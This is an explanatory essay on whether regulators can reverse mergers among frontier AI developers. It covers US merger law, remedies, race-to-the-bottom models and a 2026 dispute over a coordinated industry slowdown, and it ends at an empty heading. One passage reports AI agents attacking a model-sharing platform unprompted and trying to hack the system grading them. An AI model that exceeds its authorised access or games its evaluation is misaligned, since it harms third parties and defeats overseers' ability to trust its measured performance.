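# Can regulators reverse concentration in frontier AI once firms have integrated?

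## What does it mean to undo a merger?

A merger joins two companies under one owner. Competition authorities, which Americans call antitrust agencies, examine mergers and try to stop those that would weaken competition. They include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice in the United States, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in Britain, and the European Commission, which reviews the largest deals in the European Union. Authorities do most of this work before a deal takes effect. Sometimes, though, an authority acts after the buyer has paid and the two businesses have begun to integrate, and it then has to split up a business that already runs as one company.

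Whether regulators can undo a merger matters for artificial intelligence because there are few frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. A merger between two of them would remove a competitor and might also remove a separate group of people able to check how safe the models are. Undoing such a merger could mean several things, and an order that achieves one may fail at the others.

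### The life of a deal

In an invented example, Alder, a frontier AI developer with its own data centres, agrees to buy Wren, a smaller rival with a good model, about 400 employees and a respected team that tests models for dangerous behaviour. On the day of the announcement, each company still has its own managers, customers and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Either board could cancel the deal and pay some legal fees and perhaps a contractual penalty.

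Ex ante review is the examination of a deal before it closes. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report deals above a certain size to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. According to the FTC, the buyer and seller both file forms with data about their businesses and wait 30 days while one of the two agencies reviews the deal. If that agency wants to know more, it sends each company a "second request" for internal documents and data. The companies may not close until they have substantially complied and, typically, waited another 30 days. The agency can then leave the deal alone, negotiate a settlement or ask a federal court to halt it.

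Stopping Alder at this point would be easy in practice, since there is nothing to take apart. The CMA's *Merger remedies* (2025), its guidance for merging companies, treats prohibition as a low-risk remedy because the two firms go on competing. The weakness of early review is that the authority has to predict a merger's effects. *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2026) gives the example of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the FTC let through in 2014, when nobody could be certain that WhatsApp threatened Facebook. The agency sued years later, with more data, but by then Facebook had built WhatsApp deep into its own platform.

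A merger is consummated at closing, when ownership passes, whether or not any integration has begun at Wren. Anything an authority does after that is ex post enforcement, which the United States once mostly relied on. The US note in *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022), written for a discussion among competition officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recounts some of this history. In one case, El Paso Natural Gas sold what it had bought only after 17 years of litigation and eight trips to the Supreme Court. Congress passed the 1976 Act because ex post enforcement had proved so slow.

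A merger becomes hard to undo once the companies integrate, which means combining their staff, systems, assets and decisions. Suppose that by the third month Wren's researchers report to Alder's managers. By the sixth, Alder has moved Wren's training runs into its own data centres and let Wren's cloud contract lapse. After a year, the merged company releases a model that both teams built from both companies' data, and nobody can say which part of the weights is Wren's. Some of the safety testers have left. All of this can happen through ordinary good management, without anyone at Alder intending to make the deal irreversible.

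The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022) reports that officials agreed a review is less challenging the sooner it follows a merger's closing, partly because structural remedies might then be easier to carry out. An authority that acts early can also seek a hold-separate order, or an equivalent agreement, to keep the two businesses apart while the case is decided.

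Ottobock, a maker of artificial limbs, bought its competitor Freedom Innovations in September 2017. The deal was too small or otherwise exempt from advance filing, but FTC staff began investigating almost at once. In December, Ottobock agreed to run Freedom as a separate and viable business and to restore its employees, locations and products. A monitor and a manager oversaw the arrangement and met regularly with an FTC official. According to the US note to the OECD, Ottobock then argued at trial that its compliance proved the merger had done no harm. The Commission rejected this argument because common ownership had already changed both companies' incentives, and in the three months before the agreement managers had told the two sales teams that the companies were "aligned in our messaging".

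The Commission ordered Ottobock to sell essentially all of Freedom, and approved a sale in December 2020. More than three years passed between purchase and sale, even though the investigation was prompt and Ottobock had agreed to keep the businesses apart. An AI developer would replace its models several times in that period.

### What an authority can order

Lawyers distinguish structural remedies, which change what a firm owns, from conduct remedies, which set rules for how it behaves. The CMA calls conduct remedies "behavioural".

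For Alder, a structural remedy would mean a divestiture, the forced or agreed sale of a business or assets to a separate owner. Alder might sell only one of Wren's products and the patents behind it, or it might sell everything it bought, so that Wren becomes independent again or passes to a new owner. Only selling everything counts as an unwinding, because it reverses the whole deal.

US agencies would generally much rather see a firm sell a complete, ongoing business that can stand alone than a selection of assets (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), which the department withdrew in 2022, explains that a standalone business has already shown it can compete and normally comes with the staff, customer lists and information systems it needs. A buyer of separate assets may not discover what is missing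 until after the purchase.

The CMA lists three ways a divestiture can go wrong. The package may include too little for the buyer to compete, the buyer may be weak or unsuitable, and the business may deteriorate before the sale is complete, for instance because key staff leave. The seller's incentives make all three more likely. Alder would want a good price for Wren, but it would not want a strong new rival. To avoid creating one, it could sell Wren's older model while giving Wren's best researchers reasons to stay with Alder.

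Under a conduct remedy, Alder would keep Wren but have to follow rules. An authority might require it to keep selling access to Wren's model to other developers, and to build a firewall so that Alder's product teams cannot see what those customers are doing. Northrop, which makes missile systems, accepted similar rules when it bought Orbital, the largest supplier of the rocket motors used in them. The settlement required Northrop to sell motors to its three competitors and to wall off the motor division from its general operations, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Such rules avoid the work of separating the firms, but they leave in place the incentives the merger created, and somebody has to monitor the owner for as long as the rules last. Arnold & Porter describes the current leadership of the US agencies as uncomfortable with such remedies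 and inclined towards divestiture.

A licence can be either a structural or a behavioural remedy, and licences could matter a lot for AI companies. The CMA treats a licence as structural if it is exclusive, irrevocable and impossible to terminate, with no payments tied to performance. It treats a licence as behavioural if the holder still depends on the licensor for updates or know-how. The test is whether a material link between the companies remains. If Alder gave a competitor a permanent and exclusive right to Wren's weights and had no further dealings with it, the licence would resemble a sale, whereas a competitor that had to return to Alder for every new version would be Alder's customer.

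### Three different aims

Suppose the authority wins its case and Alder sells Wren. Ending the illegal deal only requires a transfer of legal title, so the order is fulfilled once Wren has a new owner.

Restoring competition requires more than a change of ownership. For the CMA, that change is only a means of making competition as effective as it would have been without the merger. The Justice Department's manual likewise referred to replacing the lost intensity of competition, and warned against checking only whether measures of market concentration had returned to their old level. *Explaining divestiture* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the US Supreme Court conceded in a 1972 case against Ford that a sale is only a start towards restoring the earlier situation.

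Years of common ownership may have weakened the acquired business, or the market around it may have changed. The CMA may therefore require a buyer to divest more than it bought, and a US appeals court has upheld a divestiture order that included a plant built after the merger. In a private case against the door manufacturer Jeld-Wen, the Justice Department called divestiture after a deal closes an "inherently imperfect" solution and said a court may need to order further measures, particularly when the deal is many years old.

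Economists check such outcomes through retrospective studies, which look at what happened after a merger or a remedy. How to read their findings depends on the remedy's aim. Kwoka and Valletti found that in almost half of the US cases they examined, the divested assets had left the market within a few years, but they could not tell whether the surviving assets had restored competition. Assets must survive to do that, but survival alone is far from sufficient.

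Restoring a lost capability is a separate aim, and the easiest to overlook. Before the merger, Wren's testers could examine a frontier model without asking Alder's permission. The CMA's task is to remedy a loss of competition, so a testing team matters to that task only so far as it affects rivalry between firms. Suppose Wren's new owner sells cheap, popular chatbots. The illegal deal is over and competition may well have recovered, but the capability is gone if the testers took other jobs during the lawsuit or the new owner sees no profit in their work. The capability could also return without a divestiture, if a university hired the same people and obtained the funds and access they needed while Alder kept Wren.

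### Independent safety capacity

For AI safety, the capability at stake is independent safety capacity, which is the ability to study, test or restrain AI systems without the firm concerned controlling the work. It requires people, computing power, model access, money and authority. A remedy should be judged by how much of each it restores, because a shortage of one can make the others useless.

Wren's researchers and engineers know how to look for faults in a large model. An authority can order Alder to release them from their contracts, but it cannot make them join Wren's new owner or stay there. They also need specialised chips, owned or rented, to run their experiments. Wren gave up its cloud contract during integration, so a sale that covers only staff and patents would leave the team without the computing power it needs.

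Model access means being able to examine the system, and some research requires the weights or the developer's training records, not just a public chat window. A divestiture could reduce access, since Wren's testers would no longer be able to examine Alder's systems from the day they left. Money has to cover salaries and computing bills for years and come from a source that the firm under study cannot cut off. Authority is the right to act on the findings, for example by publishing them or delaying a release, and without it a team that has everything else may still be unable to restrain anything.

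Before the merger, Wren's testers were "outside the control of the firm concerned" only when that firm was Alder, since they were never independent of Wren. A perfect unwinding would restore two developers, each checking its own models and able to criticise the other's. That is worth something, but it would not create an outside inspector where none existed before.

### Concentration without a merger

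An authority can unwind a merger, at least in principle, because there was once a separate company. If Alder had never bought Wren, it might instead have trained better models, won Wren's customers and hired staff on the open market until Wren closed. The market would be just as concentrated, but the authority would have no deal to reverse.

The law has another route here, the rules against monopolisation, but it is harder. Rijo explains that a merger remedy usually addresses a predicted harm, and the companies often negotiate it as a condition of approval, while a monopolisation remedy follows a proven violation and has to fit the conduct that the court condemned. Size alone is not a violation. If a court did split Alder, it would have to design two new companies with no earlier boundary between them to follow. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that regulators in both the United States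 and Europe are investigating the risk of monopolisation in parts of the AI industry.

A licence-and-hire deal falls between buying a company and growing internally, because a firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up itself. The start-up still exists on paper and its shareholders may be content, but the people who made it a competitor now work for the other firm. According to McDermott's *US M&A activity*, the US agencies have shown interest in new rules for "acquihires" that companies may have arranged to avoid advance filing. An authority trying to undo such a deal could perhaps cancel the licence, but there would be no acquired business to sell.

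The cost of training limits how many frontier developers the market can support, and a divestiture order cannot remove that limit. Let F be what a developer must spend each year to keep a model at the frontier, and let R be what customers pay all developers together each year, minus all other costs. Without outside subsidy, at most R divided by F developers can cover their costs. With invented figures of $20 billion for R and $5 billion for F, the market can support four. A court could split one of the four in two, but each half would still have to spend $5 billion a year, and before long one of them would probably fall behind, close or look for a buyer. Patient investors or a government could keep it going at a loss, and cheaper training would make room for more firms, but the authority that orders a divestiture controls neither subsidies nor training costs. Even after an authority successfully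 unwound a merger, the newly independent Wren would have to pay for its next model out of its own income or find someone willing to fund it.

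## Does AI safety depend on having several independent developers?

Competition law exists to protect rivalry between firms, so regulators who apply it assume that Wren is worth restoring. The benefit for AI safety is less certain, because a second developer might catch Alder's mistakes but might also push Alder's managers to release a model before testing is finished.

On the arguments alone, several developers are probably better than one at finding problems and making them public, but worse at slowing down once somebody has found one. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

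### What a second developer adds

The simplest reason to want two developers is that testers have blind spots. If Alder's and Wren's testers use different methods, each team will catch some faults that the other misses. If each team would find a given fault half the time and their misses are unrelated, at least one will find it three times in four. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, recommends that competing developers test each other's models for this reason, and cites a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic did so.

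The misses may well be related. Frontier developers train similar models in similar ways and hire from the same small pool of people. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. If everybody's models fail in the same way, a second developer adds less safety than it would if the misses were independent. A merged company could also keep two testing teams, which would share results more freely than competitors do. But its managers might stop paying for the second team because it would look like duplication in the budget.

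Rivals also have a motive to publicise each other's failures. Amodei gave OpenAI's incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing AI development, and with only one developer, no rival chief executive could have done so. But the investigation he relied on came from METR, an independent evaluator, and competitors can usually see no more of a model than customers can. Competitors also have a reason to keep quiet, because a scandal at one company may bring regulation for all of them, and a reason to exaggerate, because they sell competing products.

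A researcher who objects to a release has more leverage if another frontier developer would hire her, provided that her contract lets her move and the other company behaves differently. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which gave them a place to do safety research on their own terms but also gave OpenAI a strong competitor. Some objections can't be resolved by moving to a rival developer. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), by the blogger Rod Trent, describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned days before Amodei's essay, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

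Finally, with several developers, no single company's judgment settles everything. In a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Gail Slater, who then led the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that if a few companies control the general-purpose models that others build on, they can impose one set of preferences widely. She considered competition the best way to prevent this. Her argument works well where different answers can coexist. If one chatbot refuses to discuss a political question, the user can try another.

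Having several independent developers works badly where one developer's mistake can harm everybody. If each developer has a chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of n developers releases such a model is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10 per cent, that chance is 10 per cent with one developer and 41 per cent with five. Defenders of plurality can answer that a lone developer with no informed critics might misjudge more often. That is plausible, but its error rate would have to be about four times as high to cancel the effect in this example.

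### Does rivalry make developers less careful?

Felstead describes the usual worry as a race to the bottom. Each company would prefer that everyone took their time, but one that does so alone loses customers, investors and staff to the others.

The best-known formal version is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Felstead cites. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. All the teams want to avoid disaster, but they also want to win. Enmity, e, measures how much they mind losing. When e is 0, a team is as happy for a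 rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level of s = 1/(n × e), or 1 if that is lower. At full enmity (e = 1), two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Lowering s slightly improves a team's chance of winning by the same small amount however many rivals it has, but it adds danger only if that team wins, which happens one time in n. A team with more rivals therefore has less reason to keep s high.

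The result changes if the teams can see each other's capabilities. The winner's safety level then equals its lead over the second team, divided by e. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, at full enmity (e = 1). The leader's safety level is only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader absorbs the second team without gaining capability, its lead grows to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If the second team instead absorbs the third, also without gaining capability, the chance of disaster stays at 80 per cent. In this version, the number of developers matters only if it changes the gap between the leader and the runner-up.

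In the model, adding a third team can reduce the danger slightly when each team knows only its own capability and enmity between teams is low. The winner of a larger field tends to be more capable, so it can be more cautious and still win.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety work always slows a team down. No customer, regulator or journalist reacts to a careless team, and one team's safety research never helps another. The model therefore omits most of the benefits of having several developers. The real contest also looks less like a single race. In March 2026 a White House official, Ryan Baasch, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" that overtook one another on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A developer can survive losing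 one round of such a contest, which should ease the pressure to neglect safety, but the next round begins at once.

Competition can also reward safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. This works only if buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and care about the difference. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower risk of harm to strangers, who bear most of the catastrophic risk. Amodei now thinks that investment in preventing risks is not enough without a slower pace of development.

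There seems to be no direct evidence on how the number of frontier developers affects their safety effort. Researchers would want to see whether safety spending or pre-release testing time changed as developers entered or left. This is hard to study because there have been only a handful of developers, they have no agreed measure of safety effort, and their revenue, their models' abilities and the law have all been changing at once. Executives say that competition puts pressure on them, and they are well placed to know, but some say this while asking for permission to compete less.

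### Theft and coordination

As with mistaken releases, having more developers raises the chance that a model is stolen. If each of five developers had a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be about 23 per cent. But after a merger Alder would still hold Wren's weights alongside its own, and thieves would concentrate on the only firm with a frontier model. Theft also matters less when a model nearly as good is free to download. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Swanson (2026) points to two powerful new open-source models from China and argues that robust competition is often the best regulation.

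The case for fewer developers is stronger on coordination. If five companies want to hold back a dangerous capability, all five have to agree and then keep their word. An agreement between competitors to delay their products may also violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A single company that delays its own product is making an ordinary business decision. If Alder and Wren merged, they could therefore delay products together, which their lawyers would have warned them against when they were competitors.

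OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, similarly commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a careful, safety-minded project that comes close to human-level general AI first. But a merged company can slow down but does not have to. Its investors may still be impatient and its foreign competitors may still be close behind, and the merger leaves one fewer group of outside experts who could say that it is going too fast.

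### The 2026 dispute over a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026 the largest developers tried to coordinate without merging. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei expressed worry about OpenAI's incident and about AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, arguing that an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

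He also acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult. He thought certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, its head of policy, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

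Lehane did not expect to need a waiver. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Lehane compared the work to the airline industry, where competitors may share sensitive information for safety. The comparison fits testing each other's models or reporting accidents, which is much like airlines warning one another about a faulty part. It fits an agreed pause less well, because a pause is more like airlines agreeing to fly less, and some of the legal experts Yildirim mentions think it could count as an illegal restriction of output.

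Four consumers made roughly that accusation in a federal court in California on 18 September. Their class action, Buist v. Anthropic, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. It seeks triple damages and an injunction. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and Stan notes that it contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling, so it remains open whether the statements amount to an agreement. Several executives may each have said that slowing down was a good idea without promising one another anything.

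The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but even sincere concerns may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers said that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a private association could not overrule it. The argument that AI companies must compete less because competition makes them careless looks similar to the engineers' argument.

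An antitrust expert cited that case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel about safety agreements that November. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but would welcome agency guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

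The political response was mostly hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for regulation, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other. The administration was harsher, calling the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning that they were protecting their own position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei's essay had spoken of a narrow waiver.

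Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the plan "a cartel by another name" in which the dominant developers would write the rules for everyone else. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

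These critics have a point about motive, since a slowdown that bound everyone would suit whoever was ahead when it began. But neither Anthropic's interest in a slowdown nor Gomez's interest in open competition is evidence of how dangerous that competition is. Ferguson and Amodei largely agree about the state of the market. In August Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw bigger competitive risks in chips, power and construction, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports. A competition official sees ferocious rivalry as a sign of a healthy market, while Amodei sees it as part of the hazard.

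European officials also differed in emphasis. The EU's antitrust chief said competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing, according to the headline of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Both could be right, since competition might reduce dependence on one company's choices but also encourage developers to rush.

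Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July to give AI developers antitrust protection for work on security risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said in September that passing any AI bill soon would be challenging.

### What this means for a remedy

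If a court finds that Alder's purchase of Wren was illegal, the competition authority will want Wren to be as strong as possible, with a good model and a buyer determined to win customers from Alder. A strong Wren would help safety by restoring a second testing programme and a second employer, but it would also shorten Alder's lead, and in the race model a shorter lead makes the leader less careful. The remedy could therefore pass every test the CMA applies and leave AI development no safer than before, or somewhat more dangerous.

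A government could also let Alder keep Wren but require Alder to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do voluntarily. This could restore a check on safety without restoring a competitor.

An authority that wanted both independent developers and cooperation on safety would have to plan for that cooperation. Under common ownership, Wren's and Alder's testers will have shared results and compared accidents every day, but after a divestiture they would be doing so as competitors. Felstead warns that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even where the fear is mistaken. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said in April that he did not want AI companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Unless the agencies say in advance which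 exchanges they will allow, Wren's new lawyers may tell its testers to stop talking to their former colleagues.

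## What powers do regulators have over a completed deal?

Suppose Alder bought Wren two years ago, no authority objected, and the two teams now share a building. In the United States, a federal agency could still sue. In Britain, the deadline for challenging the deal would almost certainly have passed, and the European Commission might never have had power over it.

### American law before and after closing

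Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". According to the US note to the OECD, the same rule applies before and after closing, and the federal agencies face no limitation period. Because of the word "may", an agency has to show only a reasonable probability of harm. It usually defines a market and shows that the merger makes that market much more concentrated. The companies then have to explain why competition will survive. In 1963 the Supreme Court presumed harm where the merged firm would hold at least 30 per cent of a concentrated market.

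Under the 1976 Act that introduced advance filing, an agency's decision not to act on a deal does not bar a later case, and the agencies avoid saying that they "clear" or "approve" deals. In 2017 the Justice Department took no action when Parker-Hannifin reported its purchase of the filter maker Clarcor. After third parties complained, the department sued and settled for a divestiture. State attorneys general and private companies can also sue, and a customer's suit led to the divestiture order against Jeld-Wen. They have less time, though, because a judge can refuse them an injunction if they waited too long. A group of states lost its case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp for that reason.

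The agencies seldom reopen a deal they have reviewed. The US note cites a count of at least four such challenges since 2001. Terry Calvani and Justin Hedge, writing in the American Bar Association's magazine *Antitrust* in 2020, examined three and thought they proved little. Parker-Hannifin settled one, so no court tested the theory. In another, the companies had closed their deal while talks with the agency were going badly, and in the third the FTC thought the original filing was incomplete. Agencies more often pursue deals that the companies did not have to report. Investigations of such deals made up nearly a fifth of the Justice Department's merger investigations between 2009 and 2013, and nearly a quarter of them led to a challenge.

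Patel (2020), in *Merger Breakups*, argues that regulators should reopen completed mergers more often, because merger review is a prediction and most retrospective studies of individual mergers have found that competition suffered. He would have an agency do so only if its evidence shows that harm is more likely than not and it reasonably believes that some remedy would correct the harm. He concedes that if reopening were frequent, companies that fear a later breakup might hesitate to integrate, or to merge at all, even where the merger would benefit customers. The *Antitrust* article adds that officials might put off a hard decision if they knew they could return to it. With an AI developer, Patel's condition about remedies is likely to be the harder one to meet.

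### The du Pont rule

The authority to challenge acquisitions decades later comes largely from one case. Between 1917 and 1919 the chemical company du Pont bought 23 per cent of General Motors. The Justice Department sued in 1949, alleging that du Pont had used the stake to secure a favoured position as a supplier. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled for the government by four votes to two, holding that it may act whenever an acquisition threatens to have an effect the statute prohibits.

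The trial judge then let du Pont keep its shares so long as it gave up most of the votes attached to them. In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed his decision and required a sale. It called divestiture "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure", and said that once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. American judges still treat divestiture as the default remedy when they find a merger broke the law.

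Selling a block of shares is simple, but the 1961 remark about ease does not apply to a model that two teams trained together. Du Pont and General Motors had never combined their factories, and the critics whom Calvani and Hedge discuss base their argument on this fact. Timothy Muris, a former FTC chairman, and Jonathan Nuechterlein argue that du Pont kept shutting its rivals out of General Motors' business, so the violation was still happening when the government sued. They think a court should judge two fully merged companies on the situation at the time of the merger. As of 2020, no court had settled the point. If Muris and Nuechterlein are right, an agency that sued Alder several years after it bought Wren would have to show that the purchase looked harmful when it closed, and Alder's later conduct would count for less.

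### Why the case against Meta failed

The other main statute, section 2 of the Sherman Act, forbids monopolisation. A plaintiff must prove that a firm has monopoly power in a market and that it won or kept that power by means other than outcompeting its rivals, which can include buying them. The threshold is much higher than under section 7. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in FTC v. Meta cites an earlier court's finding that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a firm with less than 75 per cent of its market. With about five frontier developers competing, Alder could buy Wren and still be far below that share.

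The FTC sued Meta under section 2 at the end of 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had let both through. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling, and that the agency had failed to do so. He did not decide whether the purchases had been anticompetitive.

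Judge Boasberg took the timing rule from section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency sue a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC argued that a past violation that still causes harm should be enough. He replied that this "might be a sensible statutory scheme", but that Congress had not passed it.

The market had changed a great deal by then. The FTC argued that Meta dominated apps for keeping up with friends, but by 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching short videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok. Boasberg therefore included TikTok and YouTube in the market, which left Meta with about 30 per cent of users' time. Excluding YouTube raised Meta's share to 54 per cent, which he still thought too low for a monopoly. His 2021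 and 2022 opinions in the case had not mentioned TikTok.

The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. In its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), the agency said that no other court had required it to prove a violation as of the date of the decision. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the agency. In their brief, the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026), they argue that courts should judge liability on the facts when the complaint is filed and consider later changes only when choosing a remedy, because otherwise a defendant gains by delay.

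Meta has asked the court to affirm its win, calling the FTC's reading of the Act unprecedented, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Meta by noting that in 2021 the FTC itself asked Congress to add the words "has violated" to section 13(b). The House agreed but the Senate did not, and a bill introduced in July 2026 proposes the change again. The Chamber also argues that a breakup should fit the market in which it will take effect, and that the FTC could have sought an early injunction if it feared delay. The FTC was still pursuing its appeal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), and there was no public sign of a decision by early December.

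The Chamber seems to be right about the statute's wording, but the states are right that the practical effect would be severe in a market that changes as fast as AI. Even if the FTC won on timing, it might still lose the case. Meta's own expert put the company's 2022 share at 58 per cent in a market that included TikTok but not YouTube, which is also below the level at which courts usually find a monopoly.

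The ruling does not protect every old merger. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce acknowledges, Boasberg had said earlier in the case that the FTC could still challenge an old purchase while the buyer kept what it bought. The "is violating" condition appears only in the FTC's statute. The Justice Department sues under the Sherman and Clayton Acts, which lack that wording, so Alder's exposure could depend on which agency sued.

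The FTC used to be able to challenge a completed merger before its own administrative judge, under a provision that covers any company that "has been or is using" an unfair method of competition. WilmerHale's *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026) explains that the agency traditionally asked federal courts only to freeze a deal while this internal case went ahead. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubts that such proceedings are constitutional. In February 2026 he committed the agency to bringing merger challenges only in federal court, according to Kowarski's *US FTC chairman commits to bringing deal challenges only in federal courts* (2026). The FTC can still block deals there before they close. In August it won a permanent injunction against Henkel's $725 million purchase of the adhesive brand Liquid Nails, as Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel's Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026)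 reports. But for completed deals, the agency has set aside the only procedure whose wording clearly covers past conduct, at a time when federal court has become harder to use.

### Keeping the businesses apart

To get a clean divestiture, an agency needs to stop integration at the start of the case. Ottobock, the artificial-limb maker, signed an agreement to hold Freedom separate just before the FTC filed its complaint.

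The agreement was mainly meant to keep Freedom's microprocessor-controlled knees, and the technology behind them, fit for sale to another company. The US note to the OECD says that the agencies look for a monitor who knows the industry, has the experience to oversee the business and has no conflict of interest, or even the appearance of one. Disputes may take far more of the agency's time than the regular meetings that Freedom required.

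The agreement came too late to prevent the harm the FTC found in the first three months. At an AI developer, three months would be long enough for Alder's engineers to read Wren's training methods, and they would still know them after any later agreement.

Ottobock also offered to sell only part of what it had bought. The Commission refused, even assuming the smaller sale would have brought market concentration back near its old level, because the buyer would have lacked advantages Freedom used to have. It allowed possible exceptions only for some prosthetic feet.

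If a company refuses to sign a hold-separate agreement, the agency has to persuade a judge to keep the businesses separate. When the Ohio hospital group ProMedica bought a competitor, the FTC obtained a preliminary injunction that extended an existing hold-separate agreement until the case was over. No such agreement was in force when the FTC sued the Idaho hospital group St. Luke's, less than three months after its deal closed, but the court still ordered full divestiture. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that a lack of harm after a merger is weak evidence in the buyer's favor, because a company that expects a lawsuit has every reason to wait before raising prices.

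### The European Commission and Britain's CMA

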